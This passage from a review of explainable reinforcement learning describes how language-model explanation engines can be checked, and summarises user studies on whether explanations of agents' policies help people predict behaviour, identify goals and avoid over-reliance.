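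The back-translation should come from the formula alone, because a language model that is also given the original question may repeat the user's words and hide the error. Users also need the definitions of the predicates, since a word like "stuck" can have several meanings.

Some sentences have several correct translations, and a language model may not find them all. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small test in which ChatGPT found every reading for only three of five ambiguous sentences. For common questions, developers could write the alternative readings in advance and let the user choose.

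### Dividing the work

An explanation engine can use a language model for language and leave the facts about the agent to other programs:

| Step | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | Language model | The user confirms the query and its definitions |
| Choosing a tool | Language model | It declines if no tool fits |
| Probabilities, dead ends and claims of "never" | Model checker, or rollouts for an estimate | The answer gives the margin of error or the assumptions |
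| Causes and alternatives | A program that changes the state or action and runs the policy again | The answer names what the program changed |
| Wording the result | Language model | A program compares the figures with the tool's output |
| Suggesting what to investigate | Language model | A tool tests each suggestion |

Comparing the figures will not catch every error in the wording. A language model that receives the result 1/9 might write, "The robot jams in 11% of deliveries because its wheels slip." The figure is right but the reason is invented, so the engine should also remove any cause that no tool has confirmed. To check general statements about when the agent takes an action, the engine could, as Terra and colleagues did, turn the text back into rules and compare them with the agent's actions.

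Language models are good for suggesting what to investigate, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time needed to test it. If a language model suggests, based on the logs, that the robot gets stuck when there is a cart at the corner, a simulation with a cart there can test this. Without a simulator or a model of the environment, the engine can still present the suggestion as a guess, along with the number of runs it is based on.

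## Do the answers help people?

A correct answer can still mislead a user. An operator who reads that the delivery robot jams in 11% of deliveries may expect a warning before a jam, although every attempt at the passage carries the same risk. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give people a task and check how well they do it.

### What can researchers measure?

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no consensus on how to measure explainability in this field. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues for measuring whether an explanation changes what people do, using tasks with right and wrong answers. The table applies some of its measures, and others researchers have used, to the delivery robot.

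| What people do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the robot take the shortcut or the corridor? | Often easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long run |
| Identify the goal | Is it trying to save time or to avoid jams? | Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards |
| Find a fault | When does it get stuck at the corner? | Researchers have to know the fault already |
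| Choose between agents | Which of two robots jams less often? | People can choose correctly for the wrong reason |
| Decide when to take over | Should the operator send it down the corridor this time? | The test needs situations where the agent is right and others where it is wrong |
| Rate their satisfaction or trust | How well do you understand the robot? | Ratings measure opinions |

The original delivery robot always takes the shortcut, so people could predict every choice at S without understanding anything about it. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation. They also point out that the task limits which explanations researchers can test. For example, if people have to predict the next action, the explanation can't include that action.

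Deciding when to take over is closest to what an operator does. Suppose the passage is wet in 20 of 100 deliveries, and the robot should take the corridor only then. An operator who trusts the robot completely will miss all 20, and one who doesn't trust it at all will intervene unnecessarily in the other 80. An explanation that only raises or lowers trust reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, it has to help the operator tell when the passage is wet.

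### Clear explanations of good and bad policies

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Why?*, built PolicyExplainer, an interactive program that answers three kinds of question about a policy. It first trains a decision tree to copy the policy's action in every state, and then uses the tree as follows:

- For "Why this action?", it follows the tree from the top to the action and shows the conditions along the way.
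- For "Why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both actions side by side.
- For "When do you take this action?", it shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states, which leaves out rarer cases.

The tree matched the policy in at least 99% of states. In the largest task, which has 10,368 states, it could still differ from the policy in about 100 of them.

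Ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer's diagrams with text explanations from Hayes and Shah's method. They rated the diagrams significantly better for understanding, trust and mental effort. They also needed less time with the diagrams for "why" questions (40 seconds on average, compared with 98 for the text) and "why not" questions (59 compared with 87). For "when" questions, both took about 56 seconds. The times for the text leave out questions on which students gave up, so the text's real disadvantage was probably larger.

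The students decided for themselves when they had understood an explanation, then described it to the experimenter. All the descriptions they finished were correct, whichever kind of explanation they had used. The study shows that the diagrams are easier to read, but it did not test whether they help people predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

Mishra and colleagues count higher trust as a success, but a tree can describe a bad policy just as clearly as a good one. If the delivery robot had learned to enter the passage even when people were blocking it, the answer "whenever it has cargo" would be short, clear and accurate. A user who liked this answer might trust the robot more, even though they should stop it.

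Measuring trust is more informative when researchers compare agents of different quality. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues that compared two driving agents. After people saw how each agent acted in the most critical situations, they placed more trust in the one with more training.

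### Can people identify an agent's goal?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared people's opinions of explanations with how well those people used them. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One collected dots, one went after energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 online participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

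| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) | Felt they understood (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Its next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but they were correct about half as often with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although their accuracy with the forecasts was second-highest. A developer choosing explanations by these ratings would have ranked the next-action descriptions above the forecasts.

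People's confidence in an individual answer was a useful sign of whether it was right only for the videos. With the videos, people were right on 60% of the answers they felt very confident about and 31% of those they felt unconfident about. With next-action descriptions, they were right on only 21% of the answers they felt very confident about.

Accuracy also varied by goal. With reward forecasts, people recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, probably because only its forecasts included negative rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. With next-action descriptions, people did best on the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5%), but they also chose this goal in about a third of the cases where it was wrong, so they may simply have found it a natural goal for a player.

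The study had no group without explanations, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a description of the next action can serve as a baseline, since it gives no reasons. Compared with that baseline, the videos helped a great deal and the heat maps didn't help at all. The task favours explanations that look ahead, because a goal becomes clear only over many steps. Towers had developed the two methods that did best, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable.

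### When more information makes predictions worse

Anderson and colleagues had already found in 2020 that an explanation can improve one kind of understanding and harm another. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and attacks one of four objects at each decision. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its friends are damaged. The researchers divided 124 students without training in AI into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, which showed the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw reward bars, which split the expected score of each action into parts, like the reward decomposition described earlier. A third saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

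At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation. This tested whether explanations of earlier decisions helped them predict a new one. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Part of this advantage may come from the researchers telling participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, because one of the four ideas they looked for in a description was that the agent tries to maximise its score.

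The reward bars also revealed that the agent greatly overestimated the points it would lose by attacking friends. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and hit friends by accident, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants noticed the problem. All eight had seen the reward bars, but they were only about one in eight of the participants who had.

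The results for predictions were mixed. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. Participants without explanations could guess this from a simple rule, while some of those with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the participants without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. The bars helped at three decisions with enemy tanks, which the agent usually ignored, but at two of these no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

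Using the extra information took time and effort. Participants who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports 17 cases in which participants with both explanations ran out of time, compared with ten in the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people who don't need them can ignore them.

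### Teaching with wrong examples

In Anderson's experiment, no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to improve learning with a method from mathematics lessons, in which students find and correct mistakes in a worked solution.

Participants watched two simulated robots move around small grids. They then predicted each robot's path on new maps and saw the correct path if they were wrong. One group only made predictions, and a second also explained them. A third group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and drew the correct path. The wrong paths were based on common mistakes from an earlier study, such as driving through mud when a detour would have carried a smaller penalty.

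Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The two groups that gave explanations did slightly better than on the first test, and the group that only made predictions did slightly worse. The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.59 for the change in correct paths), although the thesis's abstract concludes that the new methods improve retention. With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and it could also have produced this pattern by chance. Narayan estimates that a new study would need 20 to 40 people per group.

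How participants reasoned seemed to matter more than which group they were in. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, for example by asking whether a recharge station was worth the detour. They generally predicted the robots' paths better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. Such reasoning may help, or people who are good at these puzzles may tend to reason that way.

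### Do explanations make people rely on a wrong agent?

A persuasive explanation could do harm by raising an operator's trust in a bad agent, making the operator less likely to stop it when it is about to make a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of AI advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, found that people tended to follow an AI's suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people relied more on wrong advice when their trust was high, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, and rejected more good advice when their trust was low.

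But the advice itself may cause much of the problem, with or without an explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and the online workers in about 76%. People who received no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on this over-reliance.

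People who know about the task or the AI may be less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. Online workers relied on them significantly more than tutors did in most conditions, but not when written reasons were the only explanation. *Show Me How* (2025) similarly describes novices as inclined to accept a chatbot's advice, while people who knew about the weaknesses of language models were more careful, though the study did not measure over-reliance directly.

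There is good evidence that a bad explanation of a learned policy can mislead people. In the 88-person study by Boggess and colleagues, people who received only the first reason why a plan failed did worse than guessing. None of the studies of learned policies described here measured when people took over, so they don't show whether an operator who believed a wrong prediction would let a robot drive into a wall.

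One proposed remedy is to let users form their own ideas about an agent and test them. In the ASQ-IT study, most students who could search for clips revised their first idea about a fault, while most of those who watched a fixed selection did not. One of Narayan's participants was unsure whether a detour to the recharge station, shown as a green shape, was worthwhile, and wrote of "testing my theory of green's value". These examples suggest that people will test their ideas if they have the means. Neither study measured reliance, so it is still unknown whether people then rely less on an agent that is wrong.

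### Can an explanation fit without being true?

People may also accept an explanation because it matches what they see, even if it is wrong about how the agent works. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed the explanations researchers draw from saliency maps and found that they are often subjective and impossible to disprove. They then tested such explanations on agents that play Atari games by changing the game and observing the effects. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but should not count as explanations of it.

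Suppose the delivery robot sometimes takes the corridor, and a heat map then highlights a cart beside the passage. A viewer concludes that the robot avoids carts. To test this claim, a developer can:

1. Write down what the claim predicts, which is that the robot will take the shortcut if the cart is gone.
2. Remove the cart in a simulator, leave everything else as it was, and run the policy again.
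3. Put a box where the cart was, and then put the cart somewhere else. If the robot also avoids the box, it may be reacting to any object in that place.
4. Repeat the test in other situations, and also change things that the map did not highlight.

If the robot still takes the corridor without the cart, the viewer's claim is wrong, even if it fitted the map well. If it takes the shortcut, the cart did affect its choice in that situation. The later steps show how widely the claim holds. The changed scenes should be ones the robot could meet in practice, because a network may produce odd outputs for images unlike those it was trained on.

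Anderson and colleagues built this kind of test into their saliency maps. Their program changed an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and measured how much the agent's estimated reward changed. A bright spot therefore means that changing that object changed the estimate a lot. But a large change in the estimate doesn't necessarily change the action, so the map can't show what the agent would have done.

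Even an accurate heat map can mislead people. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the most common answer with heat maps was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was collecting dots. They seem to have assumed that the network looks at the same things as a human player with that goal.

Saliency maps can still help people find some faults. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Greydanus and colleagues, who added hints to the corner of a game's image and trained some agents to rely on them. The maps helped non-experts pick out these agents because the highlighted areas included the hints and little else. This fits Atrey and colleagues' advice to use the maps for exploration. A map that highlights something irrelevant gives a developer a good reason to remove it and see how the agent responds.

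### Small games and short sessions

All these studies of learned policies used small or simulated tasks. Narayan's robots moved on grids of 12 and 30 squares, and Anderson's participants saw only 14 decisions in two hours. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, half the participants finished within about 14 minutes, although they had to learn four kinds of explanation and answer 16 questions about goals. Some wrote that the explanations or the task confused them. With more practice, they might have made better use of the reward forecasts. The studies of CAPS and of queries about teams of robots also used simple tasks and participants with no stake in the outcome.

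Three HIV researchers examined a simulated treatment policy with PolicyExplainer over several weeks, which was the closest test to a real application. They found PolicyExplainer easy to use and interpreted its answers correctly. One noticed that the policy gave similar patients the same drugs, and another said that the why-not questions made them consider alternatives. However, an expert operated the program for them, and none was responsible for treating patients with the policy. Mishra and colleagues didn't test whether the researchers could recognise a harmful recommendation.

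Short studies may make explanations look more helpful than they would be in daily use. A participant who expects a question after every clip has a reason to pay attention, while an operator who has watched a robot succeed for months may stop reading its explanations. To test this, researchers could follow operators for several weeks as they supervise a robot with known faults. Half the operators would receive explanations, and the researchers would count missed failures and unnecessary interventions in both groups.
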